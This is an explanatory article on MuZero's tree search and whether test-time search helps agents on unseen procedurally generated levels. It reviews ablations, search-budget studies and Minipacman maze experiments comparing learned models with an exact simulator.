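# Does search at test time help MuZero-style agents on unseen generated levels?

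## How MuZero searches, and how unseen levels test it

MuZero, an algorithm from the AI company DeepMind, learns to play board and video games without knowing their rules. It learns a model of the game from experience and looks ahead in that model before each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

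MuZero searches by trying out action sequences in a model before it acts. It does this during training and normally continues afterwards, when its networks no longer change. This later use, called test-time search, multiplies the computation needed for each move. The Atari results can't establish how much it helps in unfamiliar settings, because DeepMind tested the agent on the same games it had trained on. Games with program-generated levels allow a harder test, because experimenters can keep some levels out of training. Anything the agent has learned may be wrong on these unseen levels. Search might correct the resulting mistakes, but most of its benefit might also have come earlier, from improving training.

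Reinforcement learning, the field MuZero belongs to, trains an agent by trial and reward. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ (a position on a board, a place in a maze), takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$ and arrives in a new state. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the future reward the agent can expect if it keeps to that policy, with later rewards counting for less:

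$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left(\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, r_{t+i} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right)$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. MuZero's Atari agents used 0.997, so a reward 100 steps away counted about 74% as much as an immediate one. The agent's goal is to find a policy that maximizes the value of every state.

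### Three networks in place of the rules

AlphaZero searched with an exact simulator, meaning the real rules of the game. It relied on them to work out the next position, to list the legal moves and to notice when a game had ended. MuZero replaces all of this inside its search with three neural networks:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The encoder $h$ turns what the agent has observed so far into an internal state $s^0$. In Atari, it compresses the last 32 frames and 32 actions into a stack of 6-by-6 grids. The dynamics network $g$ takes an internal state and an imagined action and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state. In $s^k$, the superscript $k$ counts imagined steps, so $s^3$ is the internal state predicted after three actions. The prediction network $f$ takes any internal state and returns a probability for each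 action, called the policy prior, and an estimate of future reward, called the value function.

The encoder and the dynamics network together make up the learned model. The dynamics network returns a single outcome for each action, so it cannot represent chance; Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions to future work. The internal state need not resemble the game, and training does not require it to contain the position of a ghost or a wall unless that position helps to predict reward, value or policy.

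### One simulation, step by step

MuZero looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of predicted futures one simulation at a time. The root of the tree is the current internal state $s^0$. Every other node is an internal state produced by the dynamics network, and every edge is an action. Each edge stores a visit count $N$, a running average return $Q$, the prior probability $P$, the predicted reward and the state it leads to. Each simulation has three stages.

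**Selection.** Starting at the root, the search walks down the existing tree. At each node it takes the action with the highest score under the pUCT rule:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q_a + C\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N_a} \qquad\text{where}\qquad C = c_1 + \ln\left(1+\frac{n+1}{c_2}\right)$$

Here $N_a$ is the visit count of action $a$, $n$ is the total over all actions at the node, $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$.

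**Expansion.** The walk ends when it takes an edge that no earlier simulation has followed. The dynamics network then computes the reward and the new internal state, the prediction network computes a policy prior and a value for that state, and the search adds the new node to the tree. The node's outgoing edges start with zero visits and a $Q$ of zero. Because the tree stores earlier results, each simulation calls the dynamics network at most once.

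**Backup.** The search then carries the result back up the path. It starts with the value estimate of the new leaf, at depth $l$. At each step towards the root it discounts the running total and adds the reward predicted for that step:

$$G^l = v^l \qquad\text{and then}\qquad G^k = r^{k+1} + \gamma\,G^{k+1}$$

The search averages $G^k$ into the $Q$ of the edge it followed from the node at depth $k$ and adds one to that edge's visit count. Older tree searches estimated a leaf's value by playing random moves to the end of the game. MuZero uses its value function instead, so errors in that function directly affect $Q$.

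The selection rule decides which futures the search considers. The first term, $Q$, favours actions that have turned out well in earlier simulations. Game scores can have any size, so MuZero first rescales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the tree so far. The second term is a bonus for exploration. An action's bonus grows with its policy prior, grows slowly with the total number of visits to the node, and shrinks each time the search tries that action. The factor $C$ sets the weight of the bonus. It rises with visits, but $c_2$ is so large that $C$ only increases from about 1.25 after 50 visits to about 1.29 after 800.

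For example, a node might have three actions and nine visits so far. The first action has a prior of 0.80, eight visits and a rescaled $Q$ of 0.5, which gives it a score of about 0.83. The second has a prior of 0.19, one visit and a $Q$ of 0.6, and scores about 0.96, so the search tries it next. The third has a prior of 0.01 and no visits, and scores about 0.04. If the other actions keep a $Q$ near 0.5, the node would need about 1,600 visits before the third action's bonus matched that value. A search of ordinary size will therefore not try the third action, even if it is the right one on an unfamiliar level.

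The number of simulations before each move is the search budget. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 in board games and 50 in Atari. When the budget runs out, the agent draws its move at random, giving each action a probability in proportion to a power of its visit count at the root:

$$\pi(a) \propto N_a^{\,1/T}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the agent favors the most visited action. In the Atari runs, $T$ fell from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25 as training went on, so the agent explored less. During training, the agent also mixes a little random noise into the prior at the root, so the search occasionally tries actions it would otherwise neglect.

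Visit counts should make a better policy than the prior the search started from because visits shift towards actions with a high $Q$, which pools many predicted rewards and leaf values. The prior limits this shift, so search adjusts the network's first guess rather than starting afresh. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Grill and colleagues showing that the visit counts approximate a policy that balances a higher estimated value against a penalty for straying from the prior.

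### What the training loss asks for

MuZero stores the games it plays in a replay buffer and trains all three networks together on short stretches of them. From a stored position at time $t$ it runs the learned model forward for $K$ imagined steps, feeding in the actions the agent really took, and compares the predictions with targets at every step:

$$\text{loss}_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big(L_{\text{reward}}^k+L_{\text{value}}^k+L_{\text{policy}}^k\Big)+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

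Each $L$ measures the gap between a prediction at imagined step $k$ and its target from the real game, $k$ steps after $t$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the networks' weights, and the last term only keeps them small. Schrittwieser and colleagues set $K$ to 5. The reward target $u$ is the reward the game actually paid out. The policy target $\pi$ is the visit-count distribution from the search at that position. The value target $z$ adds up $n$ steps of real reward and then closes with the search's own estimate $\nu$ of the value at the root:

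$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

In Atari $n$ was 10. In board games the target was simply the final result.

So in Atari, two of the three training targets come at least partly from search. The networks learn to produce in one pass what the search took 50 or 800 simulations to compute. The next search uses the improved networks and produces better targets, which improve the networks again.

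### Three uses of search, two rival answers

Search enters this cycle at three points. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated them in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* so that each could be switched on or off.

1. Search computes the training targets for the policy prior and the value function.
2. Search chooses the agent's actions during training, and so decides which states end up in the replay buffer.
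3. Search chooses the agent's actions at test time.

The first two uses are training-time search, and they can be separated. For example, a variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches old positions again with the latest networks, which produces fresh targets without playing new games. The third use is optional because a trained agent can skip the search and sample an action from its policy prior, which takes one pass through the encoder and the prediction network.

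This allows a direct test of whether search helps on unseen levels. One trained agent, with its networks frozen, plays the same unseen levels with search and without it. Such an experiment, called an ablation, removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. There are two competing predictions about the result.

On one view, test-time search repairs errors in the policy prior. The prior proposes actions without looking ahead, and one trained on some levels will make mistakes on others. Search can correct a bad first guess because the imagined futures that follow it have low rewards and values, which shifts visits to other actions. Hamrick and colleagues note that methods that plan at decision time often adapt quickly to new situations, while methods that use a model only in the background, to train a policy, share the brittleness of model-free learning. If this view is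 right, the prior makes more errors on unseen levels than on training levels, so switching off search should hurt performance more there. A larger search budget should also help, at least up to a point.

The other view is that search helps mainly during training, when the policy prior and value function learn from its results. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested something similar after finding that their Atari agents played well with only one simulation per search, which amounts to following the prior. They wrote that the raw policy "has learned to internalise the benefits of search". On this view, turning off search should lower scores only slightly on both training and unseen levels, and performance on unseen levels should depend on how well the networks generalise.

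Hamrick and colleagues found that search at test time improved performance only slightly in most of their environments. Their main comparison did not use held-out levels, so the result is relevant to the second view but does not settle which view is right for unseen levels.

A null result on unseen levels would also be ambiguous. Test-time search might add nothing because the prior is already good, or because the learned model and value function fail on the new level along with the prior and so cannot correct it. An experimenter can test this by replacing the learned model with the exact simulator during search. If search then helps, the learned model was the problem. If it still does not, and the prior was not already choosing good actions, the likely cause is the value function or a prior that keeps the search away from the right actions.

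Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) point out in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* that a learned model can help an agent generalise even without search, because learning to predict several steps ahead shapes the internal states that the policy and value function take as input. An agent with a model and search may therefore outperform an agent with neither for reasons unrelated to search at test time.

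### What the learned model has to get right

Whether search can correct an agent's mistakes on unseen levels depends on how good the learned model is there. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), MuZero's training gives the transition between states no explicit target. Only reward, value and policy enter the loss.

The theory behind this is value equivalence. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the basic step of evaluating a policy, the Bellman update, which replaces the value of a state with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

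$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big(r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big)$$

A model is value equivalent to the real game if it gives the same update as the real game for every pairing of a policy and a value function from two chosen sets. The model has to get the reward sums right but may get everything else wrong, so it can ignore the background colour and even break the rules of the game. In a follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) trained such a model on a small grid of four rooms. The model allowed many diagonal moves that the real grid forbids, but the errors balanced out and every policy still had its correct value.

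A network of limited size then need not use capacity on irrelevant detail. However, the model only has to be right for a chosen set of policies. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify. The 2021 paper proves that a model with the right values for all deterministic policies is good enough for planning, because the best policy in the model is also best in the game. It also explains that leaving out even one policy can void this guarantee, since that policy might be the optimal one and the model could give it the wrong value.

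MuZero's loss does not come close to covering all policies. Grimm and colleagues show, for a simplified version of the loss and under a mild smoothness assumption, that lowering it also lowers a value-equivalence error for a single policy, the one the agent is currently using to play. (They tried adding the values of past policies to the loss, which brought a small but significant gain on Atari.)

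The reason is that training only runs the model forward along actions the agent actually took. If the agent always turns left at a certain kind of junction, the loss has no term for turning right there, so it doesn't constrain the dynamics network's prediction for that turn. He et al. found that the model becomes less accurate as a policy moves away from the one that collected the data.

The policy prior is the main reason this doesn't ruin the search. For example, MuZero rules out illegal moves at the root, where it can check the real game, but not deeper in the tree. This works because the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to actions that never occur in its training games, so the pUCT rule avoids them. The same mechanism steers the search away from legal but unpractised actions, where the model is unreliable. This is sensible on a training level, but on an unseen level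 the agent may need an action that the prior neglects, and the states themselves may be off-distribution, that is, unlike those in the training data.

### Procgen: levels from a generator

Testing this requires many levels that share the same rules but differ in their details. With procedural generation, a designer can supply them by writing a program that builds a different level from each random seed.

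The standard collection of such games is Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It has 16 games in the style of old arcade titles. The generator determines each level's layout, the look of its objects and backgrounds, and where and when enemies and obstacles appear. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. In every game, the agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and chooses from the same 15 actions.

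Cobbe and colleagues built Procgen because they suspected that agents on the older Atari benchmark were partly memorising, since an Atari game repeatedly puts the agent through nearly identical states. To show how misleading this can be, they trained agents on Procgen levels in a fixed order, then shuffled the order at test time. The agents had seemed competent over the first several levels, but the shuffled test showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

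To test an agent on unseen levels, experimenters train it on a limited number of levels and then test it, without further learning, on levels from the generator's whole range. In the formal version given by Anand and colleagues, the training and test levels are drawn independently from the same distribution, and no level is in both sets. An unseen level has a new layout and may have a new background, but walls still block the agent and coins still give a reward. Generalizing to tasks with a new reward, or to levels from a different generator, is a separate and harder problem.

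The number of training levels determines how hard the test is. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The agents strongly overfit to the small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. For comparing methods, Cobbe and colleagues recommend a number of training levels near the point where generalisation begins.

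| Procgen setting | Training levels recommended for generalisation tests | Recommended training length |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mode | 200 | 25 million steps |
| Hard mode | 500 | 200 million steps |

Procgen's easy and hard modes describe the whole distribution of levels, so a hard-mode game still contains some simple ones. Easy mode exists mainly for researchers with less computing power. Anand and colleagues, who ran the main MuZero experiments on Procgen, used hard mode with 10, 100, 500 or unlimited training levels, and trained for only 30 million frames.

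Two features of the games affect how well they test search. Their dynamics are deterministic, which suits MuZero because its model predicts a single outcome for each action, although the enemies in one game, Chaser, make pseudorandom choices that depend on the level's seed. More importantly, Cobbe and colleagues designed the games to emphasise visual recognition and motor control, so a good score depends mainly on spotting the important objects and reacting to them. Lookahead seems well suited to Maze and to Heist, where the player searches a labyrinth for keys and a gem. It may help much less in many of the other games, and an average over all 16 can hide this difference.

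Scores in the 16 games have different scales, so researchers normalise them before averaging:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{min}}{\text{max} - \text{min}}$$

The two constants are fixed for each game and mode. For "max", Cobbe and colleagues used the highest achievable reward where it was obvious and estimated it elsewhere. For "min", they used the score of a policy trained with its observations masked out, so an agent that can see the game can still score below "min". Anand and colleagues cite the Procgen paper but incorrectly describe "min" as the minimum possible score.

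In hard-mode Maze, for example, min is 4 and max is 10. An agent that finds the cheese, worth 10 points, in seven of ten mazes averages 7 and gets a normalised score of 0.5. One that finds it in two of ten averages 2 and gets −0.33. A negative score means that the agent does worse on unseen levels than a policy that cannot see the screen.

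## How much each use of search contributes to MuZero's score

The effect of test-time search on familiar tasks is a baseline for judging its effect on unseen levels. Hamrick and colleagues measured this baseline in 2020 by switching the three uses of search on and off in different combinations. Later experiments measured how scores change with the search budget.

The experiments tested MuZero on eight tasks. Ms. Pacman and Hero are Atari games. Minipacman is a small imitation of Ms. Pacman that builds a new maze for every episode. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In Go, MuZero played on a small 9-by-9 board against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur. In the other three tasks, the agent controls a simulated body. It has to swing up and balance a double pendulum in Acrobot, run in Cheetah, and stand up in Humanoid.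 The search budget was 10 simulations in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the other tasks.

### Five variants

MuZero needs a policy target to train on, so every variant uses at least some search in training. Variants that don't use full search to compute their targets use a tree one step deep, which compares actions by their predicted reward and the value of the next state.

| Variant | Tree used for training targets | Chooses moves in training | Chooses moves at test time | Median score |
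|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | one step deep | policy prior | policy prior | 46.7% |
| Learn | full | policy prior | policy prior | 68.5% |
| Data | one step deep | full search | policy prior | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | full | full search | policy prior | 90.3% |
| Learn+Data+Eval | full | full search | full search | 100% |

One-Step also trains its model to predict one step ahead instead of five, which makes it as close to a model-free agent as MuZero can easily get. The last variant is ordinary MuZero. The table gives median scores across the eight tasks, scaled on each task so that an untrained network scores 0% and ordinary MuZero scores 100%.

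Computing the targets with full search adds about 22 points to the One-Step score. Letting search choose the training moves adds 20, because better moves take the agent to more useful states for the networks to learn from. Doing both adds about 44 points, close to the sum of the separate gains. Training-time search accounts for roughly four-fifths of the gap between One-Step and full MuZero, and test-time search adds the remaining 9.7 points.

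### Large differences between tasks

The medians hide a wide spread.

| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1% | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| 9x9 Go | 48.8% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 77.3% | 86.2% | 87.7% |
| Sokoban | 69.4% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0% | 57.7% | 92.5% |
| Cheetah | 88.8% | 75.7% | 94.8% |
| Minipacman | 67.6% | 104.9% | 96.8% |
| Hero | 91.9% | 109.4% | 100.3% |

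Learn+Data and full MuZero train the same way, so the gap between the last column and 100% is what test-time search adds. It adds nothing in Hero, about 3 points in Minipacman, 44 in Go and 67 in Acrobot. Go and Acrobot pull the mean of the last column down to 81%, well below the median of 90.3%.

Some of these gaps look bigger in the raw scores. Without test-time search, the agent's win rate against Pachi drops from 72% to 40%. In Sokoban, the 88.1% score corresponds to solving 85% of levels without search, compared with 97% with it, so the agent fails about five times as often without search.

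Some of the loss may come from how the agent picks moves without search. Hamrick and colleagues had it sample from the policy prior, so it occasionally plays a move with a low prior probability. Full MuZero instead samples from visit counts, which put little weight on moves that looked bad in the search. An agent that always took the prior's most probable move might have lost less, but none of the five variants did this.

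Minipacman comes closest to a test on unseen levels. The game generates a new maze for each episode, so the agent rarely if ever sees the same maze twice. Without search, the agent loses only 3 points. But this is an easy test, because the agent trained on an unlimited supply of mazes from the same generator.

The two columns for partial training-time search contain some total failures. With one-step targets, the agent never learned to solve Sokoban, even though full search chose its training moves. In Acrobot, the agent earned no reward when full search computed the targets but the prior chose the moves. Hamrick and colleagues attributed this partly to a poor learned model, because the same variant earned reward once they added a self-supervised loss, an extra training objective that made the model predict observations.

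In Minipacman and Hero, one-step targets gave better results than full search. The Hero result is weak evidence because full MuZero's score there ranged from about 16,000 to 37,000 across training runs. Minipacman's runs differed by only a few percent, so deep search does seem to have produced worse targets there.

### How much search training needs

Hamrick and colleagues next limited the depth of the search tree during training to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations fixed. They then scored the policy prior without test-time search. In most tasks the depth made little difference. A tree two steps deep was enough for reasonable scores even in Sokoban and Go.

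Depth still had some effect. In Go, deeper trees almost always gave better priors (a rank correlation of 0.96), and the trend was the same but weaker in Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman. In Minipacman, deeper trees tended to give worse priors (−0.88), which fits the strong result for one-step targets. A rank correlation measures how consistently scores rise with depth, not how much they rise, so a shallow tree could still provide much of the benefit in Go.

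Shallow trees probably suffice because a leaf's value already carries information about the distant future.

The number of simulations mattered more than their depth. Priors trained with larger budgets were better in every task, although very large budgets hurt performance in many tasks. Ms. Pacman needed the fewest simulations, and two per move were enough to learn it well. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that their agent could learn an effective policy for Ms. Pacman with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions.

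These comparisons don't account for the computation used by search, because Hamrick and colleagues scored agents after a fixed number of learning steps, however many simulations each step had needed. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test of AlphaZero in 9x9 Go that fixed the total number of simulator calls at between 200 million and 800 million and varied the number of simulations per move from 2 to 64. About 8 simulations per move gave the most efficient learning, since larger searches left fewer updates to the network.

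### Larger budgets after training

A trained agent can search more than it did in training. Hamrick and colleagues ran the trained MuZero agents with up to 625 simulations per move on every task except Go. They kept the networks fixed and used the same tasks the agents had trained on.

Searching with the normal budget beat not searching by 7.4 points. Larger budgets did not raise the score further, and at 625 simulations the median score was 4.7 points below the score with the normal budget. As the budget grew, scores rose on Acrobot and Sokoban, fell on Minipacman, and showed no clear trend on the other four tasks.

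Errors in the learned model could explain why very large searches lower the median score, because a larger search tends to look further ahead and small errors add up. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the exact simulator. The drop at the median disappeared, but the gain over the normal budget was only about 2 points, whether the agent used 25, 125 or 625 simulations. Model error therefore seems to explain the drop, but removing it brings little further benefit on familiar tasks, presumably because the prior already chooses well there.

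Ms. Pacman was an exception, as its score more than doubled with the exact simulator and 625 simulations. A realistic model might not achieve the same gain, because the simulator contains information that the agent can't normally see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar difference between Go and video games. In full-size Go, MuZero kept getting stronger with searches up to about 100 times longer than those it trained with, and it matched AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. Across the 57 Atari games, the average score rose only slightly as the search budget increased, levelled off at around 100 simulations and then declined a little.

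Such tests share a weakness: they usually keep the search settings fixed while the budget changes. Hamrick and colleagues tuned MuZero at budgets of 10 to 150 simulations and used the same settings at 625. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares several search rules in 9x9 Go and chess using identical networks. One of its leading rules matched or beat another at most budgets but not at 8 or 24 simulations, and the paper advises tuning each agent for the budget it will use. Retuning might therefore have avoided some of the drop at 625 simulations.

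### Why training may leave little for search to add

The small gain from test-time search has a simple possible explanation: MuZero trains its policy prior to imitate the search. With the search's visit shares $\pi(a)$ as the target for the prior $p(a)$, the policy part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

This is smallest when $p$ equals $\pi$, so every update pulls the prior towards the result of the search.

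For example, suppose the prior gives turning left at a junction a 70% probability, but only 15 of the search's 50 visits go to that turn. The target is then 30%, and training lowers the prior towards it. The next search starts from this lower prior and might return 20%. The cycle ends when the search returns the same probabilities it started with. From then on, an agent that samples its move from the prior plays just as well at that junction as one that runs 50 simulations first.

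MuZero's policy network doesn't fully learn to match its search. Schrittwieser and colleagues compared play with and without search at many stages of training. In Ms. Pacman, search beat the policy network's most probable move throughout. In Go, the gap also persisted and was much larger. This fits the ablation, where removing test-time search lowered performance far more in Go than in Ms. Pacman. Search is probably harder to imitate in Go because the best move can depend on an exact sequence of replies, which the network has to evaluate in a single pass.

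MuZero also needs this gap to learn, because if the search always returned the prior unchanged, the policy target would contain nothing new. A small gap at the end of training could also mean that the search was too weak to improve on the prior, but on most of the tasks tested, neither a better model nor a larger search budget brought a large gain.

The imitation argument applies only to states like those in the replay buffer. The prior has had no training targets for positions on unseen levels, so search might help more there. Hamrick and colleagues tested this separately on new Minipacman mazes.

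### The missing test-only variant

Switching three uses of search on or off gives eight combinations, and the ablation covers five. The three missing ones all use search at test time, either alone, with full search only for the targets, or with full search only for the training moves. Test-time search therefore appears only in full MuZero, so the 9.7 points measure what it adds to an agent that already uses both kinds of training-time search.

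Search at test time might add much more to an agent that had trained without full search. The imitation argument predicts this, because such an agent's prior was never trained to imitate deep search. The ablation can't test this prediction, and it also can't show the opposite, that search is useless to an agent whose value function never learned from it.

The study's statistics do not make up for the missing variants. Hamrick and colleagues report a highly significant effect of test-time search, but the direct comparison is between 80 runs of full MuZero and 320 runs of the other four variants, and 240 of those runs also had less search in training. A second analysis adjusts for the difference in training but assumes that test-time search adds the same amount however the agent was trained. Checking that assumption would require the missing variants.

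Turning on search in the trained One-Step agent would have been an unfair test of search at test time. Its model was trained to predict only one step ahead, so a deeper tree would have relied on predictions the model was never trained to make. A fair test of using search only at test time needs a model trained over several steps, and a policy and value function trained without search. Other researchers have since added search to agents trained without it.

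Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether the results depend on MuZero's value-equivalent model, since a model trained to predict observations might support search better. They reran three of the variants on five tasks with such a model. Scores improved in Acrobot but hardly changed in the other tasks.

A different set of eight tasks could easily have given a different median. Only Acrobot and Go gained a lot from test-time search, and the paper suggests that many popular test environments may not demand much planning.

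### What later work found about search budgets

Later studies have mostly confirmed that the benefit of more simulations per move depends on the task. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on five games with only 16 or 18 simulations per move, then tested it with budgets running into the thousands. Play kept improving in 9x9 Go and Gomoku (five-in-a-row). It stayed the same in Pong, where the agent already had the best possible score, and got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman after thousands of simulations. The learned models were more accurate in the board games, which probably explains much of the difference.

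*AMBI* (Gao, Parr and Konidaris, 2026) reports a related result for a different kind of search, in continuous control. Before each action, the agent makes temporary copies of its policy and value function and trains both on imagined experience from the current state. During training, it ran eight rounds of this refinement per action. The paper then varies the number of rounds for one trained agent on a task in which a simulated humanoid walks. Scores rose with more rounds, but fewer than eight gave most of the benefit.

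In the same experiment, refining the policy while leaving the value function fixed brought little improvement, and the number of updates to the value function mattered most. This suggests that, at least on this task, extra computation helped mainly by correcting value estimates for the current situation. MuZero's tree search can't do this in the same way because its value function stays fixed during search. The evidence is thin, since it comes from ten episodes with a single trained agent.

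Whether search helps can depend on how the agent was trained. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) compared two control agents with similar networks and similarly accurate models. TD-MPC2 normally searches before it acts, while MR.Q learns a model only to improve its internal representations. The same search procedure raised TD-MPC2's scores on nearly all tasks but lowered MR.Q's. Search also chose the actions used to collect training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of search at test time. The results do suggest that search can fail to help even when the model is accurate.

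In all of these experiments, the game waits while the agent searches. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studied games that continue during the search. Its agents resemble AlphaZero and search with the exact simulator, so model error doesn't affect the results. More simulations clearly improved play. When agents with different simulation budgets played each other at 9x9 Go, the average score rose from 0.31 at 16 simulations to 0.78 at 96.

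When the game keeps running while the agent plans, the largest search budget is no longer always the best. In real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the agent could run 32 simulations per frame and plan for one to four frames while its policy prior controlled the game. The best fixed planning time was three frames in Pac-Man and Tetris but one in Snake.

Muppidi and colleagues then trained a small extra network to choose the budget at each decision. This beat every fixed budget in all five games they tried. In Tetris, the agent scored 45.6, against 27.6 with the best fixed budget, by acting immediately on nearly empty boards and usually planning longer on crowded ones. In Pac-Man, it acted quickly when a ghost was close and planned longer when the ghosts were far away.

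These results suggest that an average over a whole game can hide a few decisions where search matters a lot. Muppidi and colleagues cite the 2020 ablation as showing that the value of extra simulations varies sharply from state to state, but its published results only compare whole tasks. Their own experiments are better evidence of this variation, at least for agents with an exact simulator. The researchers leave agents with a learned model, such as MuZero, to future work.

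## MuZero on mazes it did not train on

To test whether search helps more on unseen levels, Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero agents on a fixed set of 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes, with the usual 10 simulations per move. They then froze the networks and had the agents play new mazes with up to 3,125 simulations per move.

### Generated mazes and a hand-made one

Minipacman uses a 15 by 19 grid. Hamrick and colleagues adapted a version from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). The player earns 1 point for each piece of food, 2 for a power pill and 5 for eating a ghost, which is only possible for a short time after taking a pill. Once the player has eaten all the food, a new level begins. The episode ends when a ghost catches the player.

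The maze generator first uses Prim's algorithm, which carves corridors by repeatedly connecting a new cell to the maze built so far. This leaves many dead ends, where a ghost can easily trap the player, and only one route between any two places. To make the maze easier to move around in, the generator then removes walls with a probability of 0.3.

Hamrick and colleagues tested each agent on new mazes from this generator and on the game's standard maze, which was hand-drawn to resemble the one in Ms. Pacman. The standard maze differs from the generated ones in both its layout and its ghosts.

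| | Generated mazes | Hand-made maze |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | random corridors, different in each maze | one fixed layout |
| Ghosts on the first level | at least 1, on average 2 | 1 |
| Ghosts added per level | 0.25 to 1.25, on average 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Power pills | 4 | 4 |

The number of ghosts is rounded down, so by the fifth level a generated maze has 4.5 ghosts on average and the hand-made maze has 3. In both, the player, ghosts and pills start each episode in random places.

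The hand-made maze is unfamiliar to the agents but probably easier than the generated ones. Agents that trained on it scored about 499 points, while agents that trained on an unlimited supply of generated mazes scored about 320 on mazes from the generator. Hamrick and colleagues used these scores as the 100% marks for the two kinds of maze. The mark for the hand-made maze is demanding, since an agent that always plays the same maze can memorise it. The mark for generated mazes is fairer because the agents that set it also had to handle new layouts.

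### The learned model against the exact simulator

Each agent searched either with its own learned model or with the exact simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between search budget and score.

| Model used in the search | Generated mazes | Hand-made maze | Scores start to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | −0.54 | −0.54 | after 125 simulations |
| Exact simulator | 0.25 | 0.33 | at 3,125 simulations |

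With the learned model, scores rose only very slightly up to 125 simulations, even though these agents had seen few mazes and should have had many mistakes to correct. Scores dropped sharply with more simulations. The negative correlations mostly reflect this drop, so they don't mean that a modest search made the agents worse.

The exact simulator gave better results, and the agents trained on the fewest mazes gained the most. This fits the view that search corrects errors, since those agents presumably had the weakest priors. The correlations of 0.25 and 0.33 probably understate how steadily a single agent improved, because they pool agents from all three training sets. An agent trained on 100 mazes can outscore one trained on 5 regardless of their search budgets.

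Even so, the scores levelled off far below 100%. Hamrick and colleagues analysed the results from the simulator, which gave the search a perfect model, and found that the number of training mazes explained about three times as much of the variation in scores as the search budget did.

### What the exact simulator isolates

When the search uses the exact simulator, errors in the learned model can't affect it. If the agent still plays badly, the cause must be the value function, the prior or a search budget too small to make up for their errors.

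The simulation budget is small compared with the number of possible futures. Minipacman has five actions, so trying every sequence of four moves takes 780 simulations and every sequence of five takes 3,905. The prior lets the search look further along a few promising lines, but the value function must still estimate most of the future. These estimates matter a great deal because, with the game's discount of 0.97, a reward 20 steps away counts for about 54% of an immediate one.

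Scores fell when the budget rose to 3,125, so a small budget can't be the whole explanation. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to errors in the value function and policy prior, which a larger search can expose by trying more unusual moves. Their experiment doesn't show which of the two contributes more. One way to find out would be to combine a weak agent's prior with the value function of an agent trained on the test maze.

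The gap between the learned model and the simulator also appeared in agents trained on unlimited mazes, so it is not purely a failure to generalise. For these agents, the correlation between budget and score was −0.39 with the learned model and 0.46 with the simulator. One likely reason is that Minipacman's ghosts sometimes move at random, which MuZero's model can't represent.

The simulator can also give the search hidden information about the ghosts, as it did in Ms. Pacman. The problem should be smaller in Minipacman, because edible ghosts are yellow and turn orange before they become dangerous again. But if the simulator copies the state of the game's random number generator, the search can predict the ghosts' random moves. The simulator scores may therefore be higher than any realistic model could achieve.

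### A dilemma about models and generalisation

Hamrick and colleagues drew a broader conclusion from their experiments:

1. In a hard environment, even search with a perfect model needs a good value function or policy to guide it.
2. If the value function and policy don't generalise to new levels, search will do badly there too.
3. If they do generalise, "it is unclear whether a model is even needed for generalization".

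If this argument is right, a better model may do little to help an agent on unseen levels. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that designing policy networks that capture something about how the world works may be at least as important. Equivariant MuZero, for example, builds symmetries such as rotation into its networks.

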